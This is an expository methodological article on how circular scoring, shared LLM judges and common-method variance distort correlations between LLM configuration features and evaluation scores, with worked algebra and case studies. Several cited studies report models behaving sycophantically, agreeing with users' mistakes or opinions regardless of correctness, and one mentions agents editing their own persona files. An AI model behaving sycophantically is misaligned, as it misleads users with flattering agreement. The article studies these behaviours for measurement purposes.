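# Correlating LLM configuration features with evaluation scores: circular scoring, independent measurement and causal claims

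## What is being correlated, and where circularity can enter

The answers of a large language model (LLM) depend partly on material the user never sees. Whoever deploys the model chooses which one to run, writes standing instructions for it, and may give it a character to play. To study how much these choices matter, researchers often score some property of the configuration, score what the model then does, and report how closely the two scores correlate across many configurations. But the same procedure, often the same language model, may have produced both scores, in which case some of the correlation comes from the procedure. Circularity means any dependence between the two scores that the measuring or selecting procedure itself creates.

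In a hypothetical study, a researcher collects 40 system prompts (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation starts) from products such as customer-service bots and tutoring apps. She has an LLM rate each prompt for warmth on a scale from 1 to 7. Then she runs one model under each prompt on the same 50 questions, each containing a mistake by the user, such as the claim that antibiotics cure colds. The same LLM that rated the prompts scores each of the 2,000 replies for how much it agrees with the mistake, and she averages the 50 scores for each prompt. Across the 40 prompts, warmth and average agreement correlate at .50. She wants to conclude that warm prompts make a model endorse errors.

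Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, did something similar with 13 small open-weight models. They wrote 275 personas, which are short character descriptions for the model to play, and scored each for agreeableness. They then measured sycophancy, or siding with the user whether or not the user is right, on 4,950 opinion prompts of the "Don't you agree?" kind. Across personas, the correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy ranged from −.48 on GPT-OSS 20B to .87 on Llama 3.1 8B.

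### What counts as configuration

A configuration feature is a property of what someone sets before the model runs. Examples include the tone of a system prompt, the choice of model, and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Agents, which are models that run in a loop with tools such as a browser or a command line, usually read files of instructions as well. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that gives the model SOUL.md, which holds the persona, and AGENTS.md, which holds operating rules, on every turn. Coding agents use AGENTS.md for project rules, such as how to run the tests, where components go and which conventions to follow.

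OpenClaw agents can edit their own files, so an agent's SOUL.md may change after a researcher has scored it. The edits may follow from what the agent did in the meantime, in which case behaviour shapes the feature. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents, and withheld write permission on SOUL.md to prevent this drift.

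### Where the numbers come from

The experimenter can assign a feature's value, so that nobody has to rate anything to know it. Wilson and colleagues gave each of four agents a different SOUL.md file, ran four more on different models, and varied AGENTS.md for another four, with a default agent as control. *SyPS* (2026) likewise varied the wording around a question, from a neutral framing to an anti-sycophancy one.

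When features already exist in the world, researchers have to measure them by counting or by judgment. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on the agent files of 100 popular open-source projects. It classed files of 200 or more lines as bloated and files with only one revision as neglected. For subtler faults, an LLM read each file and the first author reviewed whatever it flagged. He confirmed 58 of 62 flags for style rules that other tools already enforce, but only 16 of 28 for contradictory instructions. The review checked only for false alarms, so contradictions that the LLM missed stayed out of the data.

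Behaviour scores come from the same sources except assignment, because the study observes behaviour rather than setting it. Counting is the most common source in published benchmarks (sets of tasks with a scoring rule). Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers of 2018 to 2024 and found that 81.3% scored at least partly by exact match with a correct answer, 17.1% with an LLM as judge and 13.0% with human ratings. A single study can also measure the same construct in different ways. *SyPS* measured sycophancy by the share of AGREE answers on one dataset and by a GPT-4 judge's labels on another.

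Shah and colleagues had each model under test rate the personas itself, using a 40-item personality questionnaire, but they scored the behaviour with a program. The model had to open its reply with a phrase such as AGREE or DISAGREE, which the program converted to 1, 0 or, for partial answers, 0.5. They say that an appendix checks these scores against human labels, but the appendix contains the scoring rules and no such check.

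### Scores, constructs and error

Warmth is a construct, a property the researcher cares about but cannot observe directly. The 5.5 that a prompt receives is a score. A scorer is whatever turns the text into that number, whether a human rater, a word list, a program, or an LLM judge (a language model prompted to rate or compare texts).

Shah and colleagues' figures show how much a score can depend on the model that assigns it. The researchers had all 13 models rate the same 275 descriptions for agreeableness and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation of the ratings was .24 for Granite 3.3 2B and .06 for Qwen 3 0.6B.

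Constructs can also overlap. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), human raters who found an AI's replies more sycophantic also tended to find them more empathetic. A warmth scale and an agreement scale may therefore partly measure the same impression, even when both work as intended.

The correlation coefficient r summarises how two columns move together. Write wᵢ for the warmth of prompt i and aᵢ for its average agreement score, with w̄ and ā for the means over all 40 prompts:

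r = Σ(wᵢ − w̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[Σ(wᵢ − w̄)² · Σ(aᵢ − ā)²]

Each prompt contributes to r the product of its deviations from the mean warmth score and the mean agreement score. If prompts with above-average warmth mostly have above-average agreement, the products are mostly positive and r approaches 1. If those prompts mostly have below-average agreement, r approaches −1. The calculation is the same regardless of how the scores were produced.

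Reliability is the share of a score's variance that repeats when someone repeats the measurement. LLM judges are often less reliable than people assume. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, returned the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Even a highly reliable judge can be wrong, because reliability, as *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) defines it, is "consistency, not correctness". If a judge mistakes exclamation marks for warmth every time, that error counts towards its reliability.

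Some reliability figures largely reflect the responses being scored rather than the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) computed a standard coefficient of internal consistency for a set of yes-or-no items. It was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 for verdicts with no scoring error. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) built a questionnaire for LLMs whose scales all had an internal consistency of at least .93, but the models' answers correlated on average only .09 with human ratings of their behavior.

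The unit of analysis is the thing that counts as one observation. In the warmth study it is the prompt, so there are 40 observations, however many replies she collects. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) says that when a study varies the prompt within one model, the experimental unit is the prompt condition, and that treating single responses as independent participants is pseudoreplication. With 40 observations, an r of .50 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly .22 to .70. Treating the replies as 2,000 independent observations would narrow that interval to .47 to .53, which overstates the precision. Contreras collected 2,500 samples of behaviour and rightly based the main test on 25 models. Wilson and colleagues logged about 400 sessions per agent, but they had only one agent per condition, so they cannot tell how much two agents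 with the same SOUL.md would have differed.

### Four places where circularity can enter

1. One scorer rates both sides. If the LLM that rates the prompts for warmth also rates the replies for agreement, any habit it has, such as giving polite text high marks on everything, enters both columns (psychologists call the shared part common-method variance).
2. The feature and the outcome share wording or definition. A warmth scale that gives credit for "validates the user" already contains some agreement.
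3. The judge is related to the model it judges, or sees that model's configuration. A judge from the same developer may favour familiar phrasing, and a judge that reads "you are a warm companion" above a reply may score the instruction along with the reply.
4. The researcher chooses features on the same data that test them. Someone who tries thirty properties of the 40 prompts and reports the one that correlated best has let chance do some of the choosing, a practice known as double dipping.

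Replacing the LLM judge with a program does not remove all of this circularity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks with the same task structure or score format sometimes correlated more strongly with one another than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. A program can also measure the same behavior that the configuration prescribes. Wilson and colleagues instructed one agent to speak rarely, and it averaged 9.3 words per post or comment, against about 92 for the control. This is good evidence that the agent followed its instructions, but rather weak evidence about personality.

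Shah and colleagues' design is hard to place among the four. A program scored the replies, so no single scorer rated both sides, but the model that rated each persona also played it. A low correlation for one model could mean that a persona's agreeableness has little effect on the model's replies, or that the model rates agreeableness in descriptions inaccurately.

Two of the four sources of circularity can be partly avoided through careful procedure. Contreras did not let any LLM judge rate a model from the judge's own provider, which is an easy rule to follow. Restraint in choosing features is harder. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that LLM experiments let researchers test many prompt variations and settings quickly, whereas the cost of recruiting people used to limit such exploration.

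### Association, prediction and cause

A study of this kind may claim that a configuration feature correlates with evaluation scores, that it predicts behaviour in untested cases, or that changing it would change behaviour. Authors can easily confuse these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

The two columns of scores are enough to show that the scores are associated, given the right unit of analysis and an interval that does not understate the uncertainty. Concluding that warmth and agreement themselves are associated also requires some reason to think that the scorers do not share their errors.

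Testing whether a feature predicts a score requires new cases. Shah and colleagues call agreeableness a "reliable predictor" of sycophancy, but they computed their correlations and regressions on all 275 personas and held none out for testing. A rule that works for new personas on one model may also fail on another model. This one would clearly fail, because the correlation changes sign between Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. Success on new cases doesn't rule out circularity either. If the same LLM scores both the warmth and the agreement of 40 new prompts, its biases will carry over into the new scores and the correlation will persist.

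Showing that a feature causes a change in scores requires changing that feature while keeping everything else the same. Suppose firms that want warm bots also tend to write "never contradict the customer" in their prompts. Warmth would then predict agreement even if deleting the warm phrases had no effect on it. The published personas have the same problem. Shah and colleagues' disagreeable examples include a private equity partner who strips the assets of failing manufacturers, and their agreeable examples include a therapist for victims of domestic abuse. These two personas differ in many ways besides agreeableness.

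*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) comes closer to answering the causal question because it used further training to make models warmer. This training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by 11.0 points on versions that included a user's belief. This is decent evidence that warmth can reduce accuracy, but a few kind sentences in a system prompt might have a smaller or different effect than training.

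Assignment alone does not guarantee a clean comparison either. In Wilson and colleagues' study, the control agent's scheduled wake-up message included an instruction to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", while the agents on the other four models received a plain instruction to engage with the platform. Comparing the control's model with those four therefore changes both the model and the instruction.

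The size of an effect also depends on which change is made and which behaviour is measured. Wilson and colleagues swapped one SOUL.md for another and saw average post length vary 28-fold. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) removed SOUL.md from five agents, simplified the system prompt, and found no clear difference in the range of activities the agents took up over 30 hours. These findings are compatible because post length and range of activities are different outcomes. Shah and colleagues' data provide a sharper example. On Llama 3.1 8B, where agreeableness and sycophancy correlated at .87, the average sycophancy score was .09 for the more agreeable half of the personas and .01 for the less agreeable half, but the model scored .36 with no persona.

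## How one scorer on both sides changes a correlation

For a century, psychologists have studied correlations in which one scorer rates both variables, mostly using human raters and questionnaires. Their algebra also applies to LLM judges, but when a single LLM scores every case, its overall leniency does not affect the correlation, as differences in leniency can in a survey of many people.

### Origins in psychology

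In 1920 Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of people's separate qualities were too highly correlated to be credible. Ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality, for instance, correlated at .63. He blamed a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences every specific rating.

Campbell and Fiske (1959) built a general account of measurement on such cases in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They treat every test as a "trait-method unit", combining the trait the researcher wants to measure with a procedure that can affect scores for any trait. In one of their examples, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. The ratings were reliable (.74 to .89), and ratings of different traits correlated at .63 to .78. But scores for the same four traits from a word-association test correlated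 with the matching peer ratings at only .10 to .16. The word-association test's low reliability would cap these correlations at about .5, but they were far lower.

In another of their examples, interviews with 57 people showed a correlation of .64 between attitude towards one's father and attitude towards one's boss. A researcher with only the interviews might have been misled into concluding that people have a general attitude towards authority. When the researchers took one attitude from the interview and the other from a checklist, the correlation was .19 or .08, depending on which attitude came from the interview.

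The problem also arises without human raters. In a study of animals' drives, hunger and thirst were both measured with an activity wheel. The two measures correlated at .87, about as highly as each correlated with a repeat of itself, possibly because some animals run more than others.

*Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2003) defines common-method variance as variance "attributable to the measurement method rather than to the constructs the measures represent". The word "common" restricts the term to variance that two scores share because the same method produced both, which excludes variance that a method adds to only one of them.

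David Chan, one of four panellists in *What is Method Variance and How Can We Cope With It?* (Brannick, Chan and colleagues, 2010), describes the closest human parallel to the warmth study. A supervisor scores people in interviews and later rates their performance at work. If the supervisor likes some of them for reasons unrelated to the job, that liking raises both scores, and interviews seem to predict performance better than they do.

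### Deriving the observed correlation

Suppose that 60% of the variance in each score comes from the construct, 20% from a habit of the judge that affects both scores alike, and 20% from random error. Put both scores on a standard scale with mean 0 and variance 1. For each prompt, the warmth score W and the average agreement score A are then

W = √0.6·T + √0.2·M + √0.2·E

A = √0.6·B + √0.2·M + √0.2·D

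T is the prompt's true warmth and B is the true agreement in the replies. M is the effect of the judge's habit, which appears in both lines, and E and D are random errors. All five components have mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying a quantity by a number multiplies its variance by the square of that number, so the square roots give the three parts of each score variances of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. True warmth and true agreement correlate at ρ, and every other pair of components is independent.

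For standardised scores, the correlation r is the average of W × A over all prompts. Multiplying out the two lines gives nine products, and seven of them average to zero because they pair independent components. The product of T and B has weight √0.6 × √0.6 and averages 0.6ρ. The product of M with itself has weight √0.2 × √0.2 and averages 0.2. So

r = 0.6ρ + 0.2

If unrelated scorers produce the two columns, each column has its own M and the second term is zero. If the judge's habit raises one score and lowers the other, the second term is negative.

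| True correlation ρ | One scorer (0.6ρ + 0.2) | Unrelated scorers (0.6ρ) | One scorer, opposite errors (0.6ρ − 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −.50 | −.10 | −.30 | −.50 |
| 0 | .20 | 0 | −.20 |
| .50 | .50 | .30 | .10 |
| .80 | .68 | .48 | .28 |

When the same scorer rates both variables, unrelated constructs correlate at .20, and a true correlation of .80 is measured as .68. The measured correlation is too high when the true one is below .50 and too low when it is above, so a moderate negative correlation nearly disappears.

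Random error causes all of the understatement in the one-scorer column, because it shrinks correlations towards zero (attenuation). If the researcher removed this error by having the judge score each text many times and averaging the results, the construct would make up 75% of the remaining variance and the habit 25%. The observed correlation r would then be 0.75ρ + 0.25, which is never below ρ. The scores would be more precise, but the spurious correlation between unrelated constructs would rise from .20 to .25.

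Collecting more prompts doesn't help either. With 40 prompts, an observed r of .20 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −.12 to .48, so a careful researcher would not claim a relation. With 275, the number of personas in Shah and colleagues' study, the interval is roughly .08 to .31. The larger sample makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the judge's habit could still produce the correlation.

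The scorer's errors can also run in opposite directions and weaken a correlation. A judge might take length as a sign of care in a prompt and raise its warmth score, but take length as hedging in a reply and lower its agreement score. If long prompts lead to long replies, a true correlation of .50 could then appear as .10, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that warmth hardly matters.

Using two different scorers does not always remove the shared term. Charles Lance, another panellist in Brannick and colleagues, gives the example of two parents who both report on their child's behaviour. If φ is the correlation between the two scorers' habits, the formula becomes

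r = 0.6ρ + 0.2φ

With φ at .5, half of the spurious correlation remains. Two LLM judges trained on much the same text could resemble the two parents.

The shares of 60, 20 and 20% are only an illustration. In a 2003 review, Podsakoff and colleagues applied the same kind of formula to published estimates for human measures. For a typical pair of attitude measures, the construct accounted for 29.8% of the variance and the method for 40.7%, and the two methods correlated at .556. Perfectly correlated attitudes would then show an observed correlation of .52, and unrelated attitudes would show .23. For measures of job performance and satisfaction, the corresponding figures are .54 and .07. An LLM judge may not resemble either case, because the shares depend on the judge, the rubric and the texts.

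### The dispute over how much it matters

Some psychologists think the problem is exaggerated. Spector's *Method Variance as an Artifact in Self-Reported Affect and Perceptions at Work* (1987) found little evidence that method variance biased well-developed measures of job attitudes. His *Method Variance in Organizational Research Truth or Urban Legend?* (2006) proposed dropping the term "common method variance". He argued that bias comes from applying a particular method to a particular construct, so researchers should look for specific biases instead of blaming questionnaires in general.

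When the same LLM judge scores both sides of a correlation, that is a reason to look for a shared error, but it does not identify one. For example, a judge's preference for long texts might affect its warmth ratings but not its verdicts on factual accuracy.

Spector also suggests pointing to other correlations in the same study. If the method alone created correlations, everything measured with it should correlate, yet many pairs of questionnaire scores do not. In the warmth study, the researcher could ask the same LLM to score features that should be unrelated to agreement, then check whether those scores correlate with agreement. Near-zero correlations would count against a bias that affects all ratings equally, but they would not exclude one specific to warmth and agreement. A single near-zero correlation is even weaker evidence, because under the formula above a true correlation of −.33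 also produces an observed correlation of zero.

Bozionelos and Simmering (2022), in *Methodological Threat or Myth?*, distinguish method variance from method bias. Method variance is systematic error, and it becomes bias only when it is large enough to lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. They mainly argue that unreliable measures lower correlations, which offsets the inflation from method variance. They cite a simulation by Fuller and colleagues in which measures with typical reliabilities (.87 to .90) produced inflated correlations only when the method accounted for more than 60% of the variance.

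Such an offset has appeared in at least one real study. Lance and Sloan studied ratings of life satisfaction and estimated that the correlations between the underlying constructs averaged .29, while the observed same-method correlations averaged .30. Lance, who reports this result in the panel, says that the match may be a coincidence and that nobody knows how common it is.

But random error can offset the inflation from a shared method only when there is a true correlation for it to shrink. When ρ is zero, a method share of 20% is enough to produce a correlation of .20, so the 60% threshold is little help in judging whether a configuration feature matters at all.

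Bozionelos and Simmering also reviewed 1,710 studies from six journals and report that statistical checks run after data collection rarely detected bias. This is reassuring only if the checks are sensitive enough to detect bias when it exists. Simmering, Richardson and Sturman found in simulations published in 2009 that one widely used check, Harman's test, was of little value.

*Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff et al., 2024) reviews evidence that the problem is serious. In seven studies that split up the variance of published measures, methods accounted for 24% of it on average. The review also compared 233 correlations from 59 meta-analyses by whether the two ratings came from the same person or different people. Same-source correlations were on average 1.65 times as large as different-source ones when both constructs were favourable, such as job satisfaction and performance, and 2.51 times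 as large when the predictor was unfavourable and the outcome favourable.

These ratios are strong evidence that the choice of scorer matters, but they do not show which correlation is closer to the truth. In the table above, a true correlation of .50 appears as .50 with one scorer and .30 with unrelated scorers. The ratio is 1.67, almost exactly the average for favourable pairs, even though the single scorer's correlation is correct. If the true correlation were .20, it would appear as .32 with one scorer and .12 with unrelated scorers, which is closer.

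### What is different about a single LLM judge

In an employee survey, each worker typically rates their own boss and job satisfaction. Generous workers give higher marks to both than harsh workers do. Because each case has a different rater, these differences in generosity create a correlation between the two ratings across the survey.

In the warmth study, one LLM rates all 40 prompts and all 2,000 replies. Suppose it gives every prompt one point too many. Each wᵢ rises by 1, and so does the mean w̄, so the deviation wᵢ − w̄ does not change. The correlation depends only on those deviations and the corresponding ones for agreement. Constant leniency therefore cannot change the correlation unless it pushes many texts to the top of the scale. The extra point then raises some scores and not others, which hides real differences between the texts near the top.

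Some other human sources of shared error also disappear, such as the passing moods and the wish to give consistent answers listed in Podsakoff and colleagues' 2003 review. An LLM judge has no record of its earlier ratings if the researcher sends each text in a separate call. If she puts the prompt and its replies into one call and asks for both ratings, the judge may well adjust the second to match the first.

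The remaining error varies between configurations. Suppose that the judge gives an extra point to text in a lively, polished style, whether it is rating warmth or agreement. Half of the 40 prompts are in this style, and the model under test copies the style of its prompt, so the judge adds a point to the warmth scores of those 20 prompts and to the agreement scores of their replies. Suppose too that warmth, agreement and style are in fact unrelated, and that both scores would otherwise have a standard deviation of 1. The extra points add 0.25 to the variance of each score and 0.25 to their covariance, so the correlation is 0.25/1.25, or .20.

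This effect depends on every step above. If the model answered in the same plain style whatever its prompt looked like, the prompts that got extra points would not produce replies that got them too, and the same judge could score both sides without creating a correlation. The researcher can check this by measuring how closely the style of the replies follows the style of the prompts.

A related error remains even if someone else rates the prompts. Suppose the judge mistakes friendly phrasing in a reply for agreement with the user. Warm prompts produce friendlier replies, so the judge overstates agreement more when the prompt is warmer. This creates a spurious correlation between warmth and agreement scores that even perfect human ratings of the prompts wouldn't remove.

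Leniency does affect the correlation when it differs between cases. Suppose the researcher gives 20 prompts and their replies to one LLM and the other 20 to a second LLM that scores everything a point higher. The arithmetic is the same as for the style preference, and two unrelated constructs again correlate at .20. Updating the judge halfway through scoring has the same effect, because the old and new versions are in practice two judges.

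Different judges can give very different scores. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues had nine LLMs rate how far generative AI could help with 44 work tasks in 25 groups of occupations. On the resulting index of each job's exposure to AI, the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. The models' rankings of the tasks were much more similar, with rank correlations of .74 to .92.

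A new version of a model can differ from its predecessor as much as from a competitor's model. For a single rating, the reliability of the ordering was .745 across three versions of Google's Gemini and .756 across models from three developers. The average exposure score fell from 0.40 with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.29 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Switching between these versions partway through a study would clearly change the leniency of the scores and somewhat change their ordering.

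The safest remedy is to have every judge score every case and to analyse each judge's scores separately. Henseke and colleagues do this and also convert each model's job scores to percentile ranks, which removes differences in overall level. If the cases have already been split among the judges, subtracting each judge's mean from its scores removes constant leniency. This works well only if the researcher assigned cases to judges at random. If one judge scored all the customer-service prompts and another all the tutoring prompts, the subtraction would also remove any real difference between the two kinds of product.

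Leniency also varies between cases when models describe themselves. If 25 models each fill in a questionnaire about their own warmth and then rate their own agreement, each model is its own rater, as in an employee survey. A model that tends to answer "strongly agree" would score high on both measures. Contreras avoided this by comparing the models' self-descriptions with other raters' scores of their behaviour.

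### The condition in *Nine Raters, One Index*

In their labour-market study, Henseke and colleagues specify when shared error makes a result circular. They wanted to validate their LLM-scored exposure index against a survey in which workers said whether they used AI at work. No scorer appeared on both sides, but the result could still have been circular because the LLMs and the workers might have absorbed the same public discussion of AI.

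They write the rating that model r gives to case c, a task in a particular group of occupations, as

G(c, r) = G\*(c) + b(c) + δ(c, r) + u(c, r)

G\* is the true exposure. The term u is error specific to one model's rating of one case, including randomness between runs. The term δ is a systematic deviation specific to a developer or model version, and b is a deviation common to all the models. On the other side, a worker's reported use of AI is the true use A\* plus a reporting error e.

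Circular bias requires a non-zero b and a reporting error e that is positively associated with b. For instance, public discussion of AI-assisted problem solving might lead LLMs to overrate AI's usefulness for that task, and might lead workers to label their problem-solving software as AI while overlooking the AI in a grammar checker. Both errors would then be high in the same jobs, and exposure would seem to predict use better than it does. If the workers' errors were unrelated to the LLMs' mistake, b would only add noise to the index and would tend to weaken the correlation.

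In their study, δ poses no such threat, because there is no reason for a worker's reporting error to depend on which LLM a researcher used. The warmth study is more vulnerable because one LLM rates both warmth and agreement, so its peculiarities can affect both sets of ratings. Other LLMs don't have to share these errors for circular bias to occur, as long as the judge's errors in rating warmth correlate with its errors in rating agreement.

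Henseke and colleagues could not estimate b or its association with e, because b and G\* are both the same for every model and comparing the nine models cannot separate them. They ran indirect checks instead. A rise in exposure equal to the interquartile range, the span of the middle half of jobs, went with a 22.6-point higher probability of reporting AI use, or 15.4 points after they controlled for nine existing exposure indices. Their index also correlated almost equally with the human-rated (.758) and GPT-4-rated (.753) versions of an older index.

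The second result is fairly good evidence against a bias that only LLMs have, but it provides little evidence about beliefs that LLMs and people share, which are the main concern here. The authors accept that their checks do not rule out circularity.

They also consider whether errors in the ratings could correlate with actual use. Newer models may have been trained on accounts of what people already use AI for, so their ratings of AI's potential may partly reflect past use. The authors compared six pairs of models, each an older and a newer model from the same developer. When they measured use by workers' reports, no pair showed a significant shift towards jobs where people used AI. When they used records of conversations with an AI assistant, only the pair of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro did. They point out that this shift could also reflect the newer model's better understanding of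 the tasks.

### Why high reliability does not rule it out

Because a judge's consistent habits count towards its reliability, each score in the derivation above has a reliability of .80, of which the construct supplies .60 and the habit .20. Now change the shares so that the construct accounts for 30% of the variance, the habit for 50% and random error for 20%. The reliability is still .80, but the formula becomes

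r = 0.3ρ + 0.5

The researcher in the warmth study observed a correlation of .50, which implies a true correlation of .50 with the original shares and zero with the new ones. She would see the same correlation and the same reliability in both cases, and scoring all the texts again with the same judge would not tell her which case she was in.

Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between two maximally similar attempts to measure a trait, and validity as agreement between two maximally different ones. Two runs of the same judge on the same rubric are about as similar as two attempts can be. Using several LLMs is a stronger test, but they may still agree because they share a bias. In Henseke and colleagues' study, reliability rose from .75 for one model to .96 for the average of nine. They stress that the .96 accounts only for errors that differ between models. A bias common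 to all nine would count as agreement and be included in the .96.

Using high reliabilities to correct the correlation can make it less accurate. The standard correction for attenuation, introduced by Charles Spearman in 1904, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. It assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. With both reliabilities at .80, the divisor is .80. In the original example with one scorer, the correction turns the spurious .20 into .25 and the accurate .50 into .63. With unrelated scorers, it turns .30 into .38, which is still below the true .50 because habits specific to each scorer also raise its reliability. In a 2024 review, Podsakoff and colleagues warn of this kind of undercorrection in meta-analyses.

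To adjust the correlation correctly, a researcher needs to know how much of each score's stable variance comes from the construct and how much from the judge. One judge's scores cannot separate the two, even if the judge repeats the scoring many times. That requires outside information, such as scores from a second scorer with different biases or a sample of texts with trusted labels.

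## What studies found when they added a second scorer

The simplest way to get this information is to have someone else score the same texts. In the warmth study, people could rate the replies for agreement while the LLM's warmth ratings of the prompts stay the same. If the correlation then fell below .50, the LLM's scoring tendencies might explain the drop. But noise in the human ratings would also lower the correlation, so the researcher needs to know how noisy they are to interpret the drop.

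### Self-descriptions of 25 models

Contreras compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with ratings from people and from LLM judges. He wrote 300 questionnaire items about what LLMs do, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, in a fresh conversation each time. For 240 items, the models rated their agreement on a five-point scale. Factor analysis, which groups items whose answers rise and fall together, sorted 100 of these into five scales. The scales measure responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference (keeping to the request and withholding judgment), guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness (originality and firm opinions) and verbosity (unrequested elaboration).

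To measure behaviour, he collected five replies from each model to each of 20 everyday prompts, or 2,500 replies in all. Three LLM judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the replies on the same five constructs. A group of 151 people gave 906 ratings of a subset of 300 replies. Averaging by model gave each of the 25 models three scores per construct, which correlated as follows:

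| Construct | Self-report and humans | Self-report and judges | Humans and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 |

Humans and judges agreed moderately well about how the models behave, but the models' self-descriptions were largely unrelated to either set of ratings. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness. Humans and judges agreed most on this trait, which suggests that the models visibly differ in caution, but the self-reports correlated slightly negatively with both. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, while humans rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

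Noise in the human ratings explains only a little of this. The reliability of the models' average human ratings ranged from .31 for deference and verbosity to .62 for guardedness. After correcting for unreliability in both measures, four of the five correlations are still between −.18 and .26. The corrected correlation for verbosity is .71, but its uncorrected correlation of .40 has a wide 95% confidence interval, from −.18 to .70.

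The responsiveness row matters most for circularity. Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at .53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only .18 with the human ratings. A researcher who had only the LLM judges would have concluded that models describe their own responsiveness fairly well. The judges' ratings may partly reflect something that people also see in the replies and partly something that only LLMs share. Contreras suggests that the part only LLMs share could be a trained standard of what a helpful assistant sounds like. It doesn't seem to be a preference for long or heavily formatted text, because controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks raised the correlation with the LLM judges from .53 to .67. Favouritism towards a judge's own developer cannot explain it either, since no judge rated models from its own developer.

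However, the pattern appears for only one construct in five. On average, the self-reports correlated only slightly more with the judges' ratings (.13) than with the humans' (.09), and on boldness they correlated less with the judges' ratings. If LLMs do share a point of view that people lack, it did not raise every correlation in this study.

A self-report is also only analogous to a configuration feature, because the model produces it, while a configuration feature is set before the model runs. The closest configuration study would have one LLM rate system prompts and other LLMs judge the replies. Both sets of ratings would again come from LLMs, but one model would rate all the prompts, whereas here each model rated only itself.

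### Testing for a single common factor

The judges' responsiveness scores correlate with both the self-reports and the human scores, but the self-reports and human scores barely correlate with each other. This pattern can occur to some extent without any shared error, so Contreras tested whether one common factor could account for all three correlations.

Suppose that each score reflects the same underlying responsiveness plus errors of its own, and that the errors are unrelated. Let a, b and c be the correlations of the self-reports, the judges' ratings and the human ratings with that factor, none of them negative. Any two scores are then related only through the factor, so their correlation is the product of their two letters:

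self-report and judges = ab

humans and judges = bc

self-report and humans = ac

If there is only one common factor, the correlation between self-reports and human scores (ac) must be at least as large as the product of the other two correlations (ab and bc). This is because ab × bc = b² × ac, and b² cannot exceed 1.

The product of .53 and .59 is .32 when calculated from the unrounded figures, but the observed correlation was only .18. To fit all three correlations, b² would have to be about 1.7, so the factor would account for an impossible 170% of the variance in the judges' ratings. The test is also lenient, because the expected correlation is as low as .32 only if the judges make no errors. If the factor accounted for 80% of the variance in their ratings, the expected correlation would be .40.

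Noise in the human ratings cannot explain the shortfall, because it lowers c, which appears in both ac and bc, and so shrinks both sides of the comparison in the same proportion. This makes the test more informative than comparing .53 with .18. Under a single factor, those two correlations would differ whenever the human ratings were noisier than the judges' ratings. They probably were noisier here, since people rated about 12 replies per model and the judges rated 100.

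Contreras also reports the simpler comparison, which gives p = .04. This tests one of five constructs, with no correction for the other four. Multiplying by five, the usual crude correction, gives .21. Even a much smaller p-value would not show that LLMs share an error, because the difference in noise could produce one.

The common-factor test is the better one, but 25 models are too few for a firm conclusion. The correlation between humans and judges has an interval from .06 to .86, and if its true value were .34, the product would be .18 and there would be no shortfall. To allow for the uncertainty in all three correlations together, he resampled the 25 models with replacement 10,000 times and recalculated the shortfall each time. The observed shortfall was −.14, with an interval from −.36 to .07, which includes zero. Several of the models also come from the same developer, so they provide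 less information than 25 unrelated models would.

An earlier version of the analysis formally rejected a single factor, but it contained a scoring mistake. Eleven of the 29 responsiveness items describe the opposite of responsiveness, and the validity analysis averaged them in without reversing them. The reliability figures didn't reveal the mistake because he had computed them on correctly reversed items. After correcting it, he calls the pattern suggestive, which seems right.

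### Word counts and word lists

A program can also serve as a scorer, and its errors are unlikely to resemble those of a person or an LLM. Contreras counted the words in every reply and compared each model's average with its verbosity scores. Word count correlated at .87 with the judges' ratings, .44 with the human ratings and .12 with the self-reports. He concludes that the judges' verbosity ratings almost entirely reflect length, while people give length only moderate weight.

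The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. The human verbosity scores had a reliability of .31, so even if people judged verbosity purely by length, their scores should correlate with word count at only √.31, or .56. Dividing the observed .44 by .56 gives .79, not far from the judges' .87. Much of the apparent difference between people and judges may therefore come from having few human ratings per model. The low figure for self-reports is harder to explain by low reliability, because both the questionnaire scores and the word counts are highly repeatable.

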